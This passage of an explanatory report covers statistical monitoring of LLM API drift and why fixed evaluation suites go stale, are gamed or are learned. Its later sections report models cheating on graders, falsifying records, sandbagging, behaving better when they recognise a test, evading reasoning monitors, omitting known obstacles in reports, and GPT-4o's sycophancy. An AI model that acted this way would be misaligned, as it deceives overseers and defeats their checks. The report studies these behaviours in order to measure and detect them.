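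Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. So none of the 37 suspected changes has a confirmed cause.

The border-input method of Chauvin and colleagues produced one confirmation. They found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. Earlier, they had monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the baseline for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition.

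In one of the eight cases, the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. The company had announced this in its public changelog, so customers could have learned of it there without running any test. Chauvin argues in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that small changes are acceptable if providers disclose them, because customers can then check their own applications.

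Eight changes in 23 days amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate from log-probability tracking. With so few changes, the true rate for these endpoints could plausibly be between 1 and 5. The two studies also followed different endpoints and used different alarm rules, so the difference isn't evidence that changes became more common.

Stability Arena, the public website of Leshin and colleagues, shows how much hosts of the same model can differ in stability. In November 2025 they monitored the open-weight model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct as served by several companies. The endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, showed no change, while at DeepInfra nearly every new fingerprint raised an alarm.

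DeepInfra probably did not replace the model every few hours. A host that spreads requests over different kinds of hardware could produce the same pattern, because each fingerprint would contain a different mix of answers. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that such randomness can make it hard to distinguish a change from an endpoint that is always somewhat unstable. An operator has no stable baseline for such an endpoint, so a more sensitive test would only raise more alarms.

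### AI Stupid Level's detectors

AI Stupid Level's *How we test AI models and detect drift* describes a public website that tests the quality of models' work rather than looking for any change in behavior. Every four hours, each model attempts seven coding tasks seven times each. Suites for reasoning and tool use run once a day. A Page-Hinkley detector, the variant of CUSUM that needs no recorded baseline, monitors the daily results of each suite.

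Scores run from 0 to 1. The detector ignores the first 0.01 of each day's shortfall, adds up the rest, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 0.30. A lasting fall of 5 points out of 100 adds 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 a day at first and should take 7 or 8 days to detect. A fall of 2 points adds only 0.01 a day, and the running average adjusts to the lower scores before the total gets near 0.30.

The website's operators tested these settings by inserting falls of known size into simulated scores, with 400 repetitions for each combination. The table gives the share of falls that the detector found within 30 days and the median delay:

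| Day-to-day standard deviation | 3-point fall | 5-point fall | 10-point fall | False alarms per detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 91%, 18 days | 100%, 8 days | 100%, 3 days | None in 44,000 days |
| 3 points | 88%, 15 days | 100%, 7 days | 100%, 3 days | One in about 4,400 days |
| 5 points | 84%, 11 days | 98%, 5 days | 99%, 2 days | One in about 180 days |

Noise affects false alarms far more than it affects detection. The website covers 25 models with three detectors each. If all 75 series had a standard deviation of 3 points, the operators could expect a false alarm about every two months. At 5 points, they would get one every two or three days.

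The tool-use scores are the noisiest, with a median standard deviation of 3.9 points. For these, the operators raised the threshold to 0.50 and required the sum to stay above it for three daily runs. In simulations, this reduces false alarms to about one every three to four months across all models. But with these settings, the detector detects fewer than half of 3-point drops within 30 days and takes a median of 15 days to detect a 5-point drop.

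On November 8, 2026, AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* showed that all 75 detectors had enough data to work and none had raised an alarm. If the simulations are realistic, this is good evidence that no monitored model had been down 5 points or more for a month. It provides almost no evidence about losses of 2 points or less.

The website also runs a faster check, in which each model answers two fixed questions twice every hour. A significance test compares the last 6 and 24 hours with the week before. The check raises an alarm only if the score falls by at least 12 points and the p-value is below 0.01. When the operators inserted a fall from 100 to 50 into past records, the check found it all 22 times, with a median delay of four hours. However, that is a very large fall, and 22 detections out of 22 are still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 13%.

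Until September 13, 2026, an earlier version of this check reported an incident whenever a model's 24-hour average fell by 10%, without any significance test, and it cut off answers at 500 tokens. The operators have retracted all 446 incidents it reported.

A rough calculation shows how easily such a rule can raise false alarms. If the average comes from 96 independent pass-or-fail answers and the true pass rate is 80%, the standard error is 4.1 points. A 10% fall, or 8 points, is then only about two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a fall that large on 2% to 3% of days for each model, and more than once every two days across 25 models.

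### A public safety suite

AI Stupid Level also runs a safety suite of 18 prompts designed to provoke harmful or manipulated answers. It sends each model one of these prompts every four hours, or six a day. If a model's unsafe rate rose from 1% to 2%, a CUSUM with the usual threshold of 5.9 would need about 1,500 responses to detect the change, and this suite would take eight months to collect them.

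Safer models are harder to monitor in this way because it takes more attempts to detect a doubling when the starting rate is lower. For a suite that measures how often AI agents cheat on their tasks, the same CUSUM formula gives about 360 attempts to detect a rise from 4% to 8%, and about 1,900 to detect a rise from 0.8% to 1.6%.

### MarginLab's 50 coding tasks a day

MarginLab tests Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 50 tasks a day from the benchmark SWE-Bench-Pro. It runs the same program that customers use, so it can detect changes in the program as well as in the model.

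In January 2026 the tracker showed a fall in the pass rate from a baseline of 58% to 54% over 655 attempts, about 13 days of results. If the 58% is exact, the standard error is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 655) = 1.93 percentage points

and the fall is about 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual 5% threshold. But the baseline was also an estimate. If it came from as many attempts as the new figure, the fall would be only 1.5 standard errors. MarginLab also updates its daily, weekly and monthly figures every day, which gives chance many opportunities to produce a significant result.

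A developer on the Claude Code team responded that a fault entered the program on January 26 and that the team removed it on January 28, which may explain part of the fall. A drop of 4 points over 655 attempts means about 26 fewer successes. If the fault caused all of them, the pass rate for the 100 to 150 attempts made on those days would have fallen by 17 to 26 points. The daily scores would probably show a drop that large, so they are better evidence about this fault than the monthly average.

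*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists the thresholds that the tracker later used for a significant change: 13.8 points for one day's 50 attempts, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. The binomial formula gives slightly higher thresholds for the two longer periods, about 5.2 and 2.6 points.

These thresholds are smaller than the changes the tracker can reliably detect. If the true pass rate falls by exactly the threshold, random variation will put the measured fall below it about half the time. If the pass rate starts at 60%, the tracker has 80% power to detect a true fall of about 19 percentage points from one day's results, 7 from a week's and 4 from four weeks'.

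Detecting a drop from 60% to 57% with 80% power takes about 2,100 attempts, or six weeks at 50 a day, even if the baseline is exact and the operator checks the results only once. A daily CUSUM with a threshold of 5.9 would take about nine weeks.

A co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark recommended testing 300 tasks five to ten times a day. Those 1,500 to 3,000 daily attempts would reveal a 3-point fall within a day or two. The tracker's operators estimated that 50 tasks a day would cost $100 to $150 at the prices Anthropic charges developers, although they pay much less through a monthly subscription. At developer prices, the larger suite would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

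### The GPT-4 comparison of 2023

Collecting more responses doesn't help if the operator misreads what has changed. The best-known example is the 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, whose test on prime numbers, described earlier, made a change in how the model tended to answer look like a loss of ability.

In the same study, the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. With 50 problems, the difference is about five standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the June version had begun to add formatting marks around its code. The marks stopped the code from running unedited, but the study did not test whether the code itself was correct.

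A developer whose software ran GPT-4's answers directly would still have wanted an alarm, because the new format would have broken the software. The alarm would have been evidence that the format had changed, but not that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

Chauvin and colleagues add that OpenAI openly presented the March and June models as different versions. The study therefore compared two releases and is not evidence that OpenAI changed a model without telling its customers.

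### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives the details:

- From August 5, the company's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests until August 29, when a routine change in load balancing made it more common. It peaked at 16% for one hour on August 31.
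- From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong. English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.
- Around the same date, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. As a result, the step that selects the next token sometimes dropped the most likely one.

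None of Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations or performance measurements showed what users were reporting. Part of the company's explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, is that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes."

A test that scores only the final result can miss most of the effect of such a problem. Suppose a coding task takes 20 steps, a fault raises the error rate per step from 1% to 2%, and the model recovers from nine errors in ten. The extra errors then make about 2 more tasks in 100 fail. Detecting a fall in the pass rate from 60% to 58% takes about 4,700 attempts. If the grader counted errors at each step instead, and the errors were independent, about 50 attempts would be enough.

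Dilution made the routing fault even harder to find. Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the misrouted answers were. The table assumes that the pass rate on a set of coding tasks is normally 60% and that the wrong servers lower it by 20 points:

| Share of requests sent to the wrong servers | Fall in the overall pass rate | Attempts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 points | 47 |
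| 16% (worst hour) | 3.2 points | about 1,850 |
| 0.8% (most of August) | 0.16 points | about 740,000 |
| 0.18% (peak on Amazon Bedrock) | 0.036 points | about 15 million |

No customer's suite could have found the fault during most of August. Anthropic could have found it with about 50 attempts on each type of server, because testing the servers separately removes the dilution. It has since begun running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which will help most with faults like this one if it also analyzes the results by type of server.

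Customers who reached the model through other companies would have been even less likely to notice the fault. It affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and fewer than 1 in 250,000 requests on Google's Vertex AI. A suite therefore has to use the same route to the model as the application it protects.

The faulty routing was also "sticky", so once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-up messages too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. If all the requests in a run stuck to one server, a suite would record occasional very bad runs instead of a small fall in every run. The average over several weeks would hide this pattern, but a Shewhart chart would be more likely to show it because it evaluates each run separately.

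Detecting the stray characters required a different grading rule. An English answer should almost never contain an unexpected Thai word, so a simple program could raise an alarm at the first one. If the fault affected 1 in 1,000 responses, the example suite of 1,000 responses a day would have a 95% chance of catching it within three days using its existing prompts. Anthropic later added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

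The compiler fault was the least predictable of the three. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, depending on details such as the batch size. A monitor that checks only token probabilities might have missed the fault, because it lay in the later step that selects a token. A unit test (an automatic test of a single component) could have compared the tokens selected in that step with an exact calculation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of such tests.

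By late August, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, developers were widely sharing examples of Claude's poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's change in load balancing. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations.

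Anthropic fixed the routing logic on September 4, a month after the fault began. It reversed a faulty software update that affected Claude Opus 4.1 sooner, after 56.5 hours, according to a notice quoted by Willison. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the incident, Anthropic thanked users for the detailed reports that helped it find the faults.

### Claude Code's three changes of 2026

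A second series of complaints began in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The model's API, through which developers send requests directly, was unaffected. A replay suite that used the API would have correctly shown no change while Claude Code's users were getting worse results.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the program's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown that, for most tasks, medium effort slightly reduced intelligence and greatly shortened waiting times. Anthropic considered this a good tradeoff, but many users disagreed, and it restored the higher setting on April 7. The tests had detected the loss in intelligence, so the mistake was in how much loss Anthropic was willing to accept.

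On March 26, Anthropic made a change intended to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. This would make the session cheaper to resume. Because of an error, the program deleted the reasoning again at every later turn. According to InfoQ (2026), Claude kept working but with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach.

The change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use. A suite that starts a new session for each prompt and finishes within minutes would never trigger this fault, however many times it ran. A single test that paused a conversation for an hour and then continued it for several turns might have shown it.

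Even that test could have missed the fault inside Anthropic. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so the company missed it even when testing the builds meant for customers. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the fault on April 10. It has since said that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as customers.

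On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. During the later investigation, the company removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

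A company that runs many evaluations will sometimes see a drop in one of them by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed the same drop. If 3% means three percentage points from a pass rate of about 60%, a test needs about 2,100 attempts to detect the drop reliably. The choice of tasks and the number of attempts may therefore both have affected whether each set of evaluations detected the drop, but Anthropic hasn't published the size of either set.

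Users again reported the problem. The company began investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. On April 2, according to the blog rentierdigital, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a public report with records from 6,852 Claude Code sessions and the dates of the regressions. Records from real use can include long sessions and pauses that a replay suite leaves out.

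Anthropic had announced some of the changes. Fortune (2026) reports that the company first pointed to its public changelog and later published a full explanation. Customers can use a changelog to decide when to run extra tests, but Anthropic couldn't have listed the deletion error because it didn't know about it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's tests missed a change in GPT-4o for a different reason. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed even their foolish or harmful ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

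*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the tests OpenAI ran before releasing a model update, none of which measured sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

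A larger trial would not have solved this problem. It would have shown with more certainty that users liked the new version and strengthened the case for releasing it. Prompts that test for flattery could have revealed the change with little data. For example, if the old model praised a plainly bad plan 10% of the time and the new one 30%, about 60 responses from each version would give 80% power to detect the difference.

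### Which failures needed more data and which needed other tests

For each fault, the table shows what would have happened if the companies had only repeated their existing tests more often, and what could have found the fault sooner. The figures use the assumptions above.

| Fault | More repetitions of the same tests | A more direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Routing fault, 0.8% of requests | About 740,000 attempts | About 50 attempts on each type of server |
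| Routing fault, 16% of requests | About 1,850 attempts within the worst hour | The same |
| Stray characters | Little help if the grader scored only final results | A check for unexpected characters |
| Compiler fault | Some help, because the fault came and went | A direct test of token selection |
| Lower reasoning effort | Unnecessary, since the tests had shown the loss | A stricter limit on acceptable loss |
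| Deleted reasoning | No help | A long session with an hour's pause |
| Word limits | Help only if the tasks were sensitive to the limits | A broader set of tasks, with about 2,100 attempts |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | No help | Prompts that invite flattery |

Catching most of these faults would have required a different prompt, grading rule or place to test. More data alone would have been a practical remedy for few of them. The list may exaggerate this pattern, because faults that ordinary tests catch before release rarely become public incidents.

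User complaints helped expose the faults in all three incidents, and a company can also track complaints on a control chart. Suppose a service has 100,000 sessions a day and users complain about 1% of them. If complaints were independent, a 10% increase, from 1,000 a day to 1,100, would be more than three standard deviations. In practice, news of a problem prompts more people to complain. If such influences make the daily count vary by another 10%, the same increase is only about one standard deviation, and a CUSUM with a threshold of 5.9 would need about 13 days to detect it.

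That would still be useful for a fault that lasts a month. But complaints are a poor way to detect bad behavior that users enjoy. In OpenAI's trial, people seemed to like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and its faults became obvious only after people publicly shared answers they found alarming.

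## Why fixed suites go stale or get learned

Many of the faults in those incidents went unnoticed because nobody had written the right test. An unchanged suite of good prompts can also lose its value over time. The model may become so safe that it passes nearly every test, people may start using the model differently, or the model may learn the test itself.

### Saturation

A suite is saturated when the model passes almost every item. Even a serious weakening of the model's safety then barely moves the results. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), make it possible to compare the same weakening at different unsafe rates p. A rise of one unit multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by about 2.7, whatever the starting rate. The table shows how many responses a CUSUM with a threshold of 5.9 needs to detect such a rise:

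| Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | about 50 |
| 12% | 27% | about 70 |
| 1.8% | 4.7% | about 350 |
| 0.25% | 0.67% | about 2,400 |
| 0.03% | 0.09% | about 17,600 |

At 1,000 responses a day, the example suite would detect the rise from 12% within a single run. It would need about 18 days to detect the rise from 0.03%.

For a small shift of δ in the log-odds, the information per response is about δ² p(1 − p)/2, which is largest when p is 50%.

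Tests of ability saturate in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the mathematics test FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. If 99.9% is a pass rate, a fall of one unit of log-odds lowers it to 99.7%, and the CUSUM needs about 5,900 attempts to detect that. It needs about 54 attempts to detect the same fall in log-odds from a pass rate of 80%.

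A single new model can saturate a safety test by reducing the count of bad outcomes to zero, after which the test can't show further improvement. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a very hard hacking exercise in which a model can cheat by attacking a server outside the exercise. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs, close to the rate at which a test is most sensitive, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In a separate test of simulated office work, GPT-6 Astra had no misaligned outcomes in four of seven categories, including destructive actions and weakened security.

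### Broken items

Scores on SWE-bench Pro, the programming benchmark from which MarginLab takes its daily tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 2.6 in log-odds. Another gain of that size would bring the score to 98%, which models may never legitimately reach because many of the tasks are broken.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code examined these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so some of those may be broken too.

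In one broken task, the instructions specify a line that begins with one space, but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. If a later version happened to write two spaces, its score would rise even though it was no better at programming.

Other tests are too lenient and pass incomplete work. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task earns only 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must also pass at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests could explain much of this. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, although the figure from the agents' review was only 4.1%.

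In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, but it has now retracted that recommendation. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the original recommendation. OpenAI audited 138 of the older benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution.

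Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Broken tasks could therefore account for most of the remaining failures. The audit doesn't show that 59.4% of all tasks are flawed, since o3 solved most of the others reliably.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, checked whether software maintainers would accept patches (proposed code changes) that pass SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of the original projects reviewed 296 patches from five models without knowing who or what had written them. They accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had already adopted, so METR adjusted the models' results to account for this. Even after the adjustment, the share of tasks with an acceptable patch was about 24 percentage points below the score from the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches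 that passed those tests.

The automatic score also rose 9.6 points a year faster across successive models. METR considers this weak evidence because the difference is significant only at the 10% level and mostly disappears when the comparison includes only the best model of each period. If the difference is real, a fixed grader overstates improvement as well as ability.

METR found only one task in 27 where the automatic tests had rejected a valid patch, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but the samples differ. METR looked at failed patches, many of them from older models and probably rejected because the code was wrong. OpenAI looked at the tasks that a stronger model kept failing. As models improve, broken tasks make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

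### What unresponsive items cost

In drift detection, a broken item rarely causes false alarms, because the baseline contains it too. The damage is to sensitivity. Suppose a real change moves the rate on working items by Δ, while a share f of the items doesn't respond to it at all. The average over the suite then moves by only

visible change = (1 − f) × Δ

The number of responses needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the visible change. If the variance stays the same, this gives

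responses needed = n₀ / (1 − f)²

where n₀ is the number needed if every item responds. With half the items unresponsive, the operator needs four times as many responses. The same arithmetic explains why a fault that reaches only 16% of requests takes 39 times as many responses to find. In the example suite, a rise from 1% to 1.3% would look like a rise to 1.15%, and the delay would grow from 14 days to about 54.

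The formula assumes that unresponsive items vary as much as the others. If they always give the same result, they add no noise, and the variance is multiplied by 1 − f. The number of responses needed then grows only by a factor of 1/(1 − f). To benefit from this, the operator has to calculate the alarm threshold from the actual variance of the baseline rather than from the binomial formula.

| Share of unresponsive items | Visible part of a real change | Responses needed if these items are as noisy as the rest | Responses needed if they always give the same result |
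|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.2 times as many | 1.1 times |
| 30% | 70% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 20% | 25 times | 5 times |

MarginLab's tracker needs about 2,100 attempts, or six weeks of results, to reliably detect a fall from 60% to 57%. If 30% of its tasks don't respond to such a change, it needs between 3,000 and 4,300 attempts, or 9 to 12 weeks of results.

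### Aging

A suite goes stale when people start using the model differently but the suite's prompts stay the same. The formula above doesn't capture this problem, because every item may still respond to a change in the model.

Suppose the suite contains only short conversations, where the unsafe rate is 1%, while the rate in long agent sessions is 3%. If long agent sessions grow from 5% to 40% of use, the overall unsafe rate rises from 1.1% to 1.8%, but the rate measured on the suite stays at 1%. The model has not drifted, because it responds to any given prompt as it did before, but its users encounter unsafe behavior more often.

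OpenAI ran into this problem with a model built for long tasks. After several incidents, the company paused the model's internal use and rebuilt its safeguards. It concluded that tests should match the kinds of tasks and session lengths found in real use. Checking whether each action is allowed isn't enough, because a series of permitted actions can cause harm.

A suite can also go stale when the instructions or tools around a model change. OpenAI tested its models on simulated office work with and without a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes was 18.8% without the policy and 8.0% with it. If a provider made this policy the default and an operator kept running the suite without it, the suite would overstate the current risk by more than a factor of two.

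Grading rules can become outdated too. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI increased the kinds of misaligned behavior its monitor tracks from 6 to 11. Making the same change halfway through a series of runs would act like a grader update, while keeping the old rule would leave out the added kinds.

Outsiders have a hard time noticing that a suite has aged because they need to know how people currently use the model. Users' conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that AI companies usually can't share them with independent researchers. A business that monitors its own application, however, can compare the suite with its recent requests. Developers can also replay recent conversations, the method proposed in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

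### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data contained the test items or their answers. Public tests are particularly at risk. For example, the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from open-source projects that many model developers use as training data, so a model can learn a solution even if nobody trains it on the benchmark.

OpenAI checked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for contamination. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the correct solution and the tests, and had 15 turns with each model to draw out what it had memorized. After each turn, a judge model rated how much task-specific information had appeared. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

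All three models had memorized parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the essential code change after seeing a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the problem and the solution when given only a task's ID.

These examples show that contamination exists, but OpenAI doesn't report the share of tasks affected, so we can't tell how much it raised the scores. A more direct sign is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one, the hidden test required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

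The same search found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete solution there. OpenAI advises anyone who publishes a test to protect it with a password and add canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that let developers find the test in their training data and remove it.

A private suite is safer, but its operator still sends every prompt to the provider, whose rules determine whether the prompts end up in training data. The prompts alone reveal less than a published test with its solutions, but a developer could still use them to train the model to refuse.

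### Training and selecting models against a suite

A model can also adapt to a suite that never enters its training data. If a developer compares several versions on the suite and releases the one with the best result, this selection favors versions that do well on those particular items.

Part of this advantage is luck. Suppose ten versions all have a true unsafe rate of 1%, and the developer collects 1,000 responses from each. The version with the fewest unsafe responses will have only 5 or 6 on average, instead of 10. On the next run, it will average 10 again. The developer therefore needs a baseline from new responses, as does an operator who selects prompts by their results.

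New responses to the same prompts remove only part of the advantage. One version may really be safer on these 200 prompts through an accident of training, but no safer on others. Every later run on the same prompts will then show an improvement that users don't experience.

Training against a test can still be worthwhile. OpenAI built tests from incidents with its long-running model and found that improving the model's performance on them also made its behavior safer in real use. Improvements are more likely to carry over in this way when the test covers a broad kind of failure instead of a few fixed prompts.

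Developers turn the misbehavior they catch into tests and then improve the model on those tests. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) warns that this process may favor any versions that misbehave only where nobody is monitoring them, because they give developers less to catch.

A model can also exploit the grader. METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks more often than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate solutions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. An operator who counted them as ordinary successes could mistake an increase in cheating for an increase in skill.

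### Evaluation awareness

A model that has never seen a particular test may still recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Some early evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that part of its good behavior depended on recognizing the test, although suppressing internal activity can have other effects.

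OpenAI traced how such reasoning developed in o3 during reinforcement learning, when the model was rewarded for successful answers on tasks meant to improve its abilities. During this stage, before any safety training, the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on ability tests. The training included no alignment tests, so the model didn't learn the habit by practicing on them.

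The model also reasoned more about rewards, graders and monitoring in general, which OpenAI calls metagaming. A longer chain of thought (the model's written reasoning) doesn't explain the increase. In a test where a model can falsify records, metagaming became steadily more common while the chain of thought stayed about the same length.

Later training made the results harder to interpret. In the record-keeping test, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of the ability training and release, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had become honest or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In a test of whether the model deliberately underperforms, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, so more metagaming doesn't always go with better behavior.

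A fixed rule for spotting such reasoning can also go out of date. During training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading or monitoring it. OpenAI needed extensive manual review to find these terms, and a keyword list written at the start would have missed them.

Newer models show more awareness of being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports tests by its own staff and by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. For Anthropic's models, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from a pipeline that uses a model's internal activity to assess whether awareness of a test affected one of the model's choices.

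| Test | Newer model | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated internal coding sessions at OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% |
| Apollo Research's tests of deception and sabotage | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% | GPT-5.5: 27.7% |
| Anthropic's automated behavior audits | Claude Mythos 5.2: 43% | Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5: 32% to 36% |

(The first two rows count awareness that the model wrote down, and the third relies on internal activity, so the rows aren't comparable with one another.)

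Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about GPT-6 Astra's alignment. The system card suggests that a test can be treated much like a contaminated one if the model reasons about how it is being graded.

A rough calculation shows how much the awareness that models write down could hide. If a model recognizes a share a of the test prompts and always behaves safely on those, then

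measured unsafe rate = (1 − a) × real unsafe rate

A rise in *a* from 27.7% to 41.1% could hide a 23% increase in the real rate, leaving the measured rate level. A rise from 2.8% to 9.6% could hide an increase of only about 8%. Awareness of this size can't explain the largest improvements. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000, about 1/200 as often. Even if Astra had recognized half the runs as tests and behaved well in all of them, its real rate would be only twice the measured one.

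OpenAI's comparison of coding sessions is further evidence of this. Over 54,218 matched tasks, GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer serious misalignment flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Excluding every task in which either model showed written signs of awareness increased the difference slightly, to 57%. Neither figure accounts for awareness that a model doesn't write down.

That gap matters more for the next release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card reports that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning.

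Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models become more aware of being tested. This follows only if awareness makes a model behave better in tests than in use. If awareness has no effect, equal scores mean equal behavior, and if it makes the model behave worse in tests, the new model may be safer than the old one.

The last possibility has some support. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models on safety tests and on similar decisions in real use. In the tests, an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring.

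Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to the success rate. Telling them the grader's correct objective raised the rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect from a single line added to a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. The line was "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With it, the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate moved only from 57% to 53%. The line does more than announce a test, because it also hints that the test concerns behavior, which may explain why the result differs from that of Hsu and Arnesen. The comparison used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

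A model's awareness of being tested is a smaller problem for a replay suite when it stays constant than when it changes. If the model recognizes the same share of prompts as tests before and after a change, the operator loses sensitivity but can still see the direction of the change. If an update makes the model better at recognizing tests, the measured unsafe rate can change even though behavior in real use has not. cheema criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often awareness occurs with little or no estimate of how it changes behavior. An operator would need that estimate to correct the results.

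### Hidden declines and false improvements

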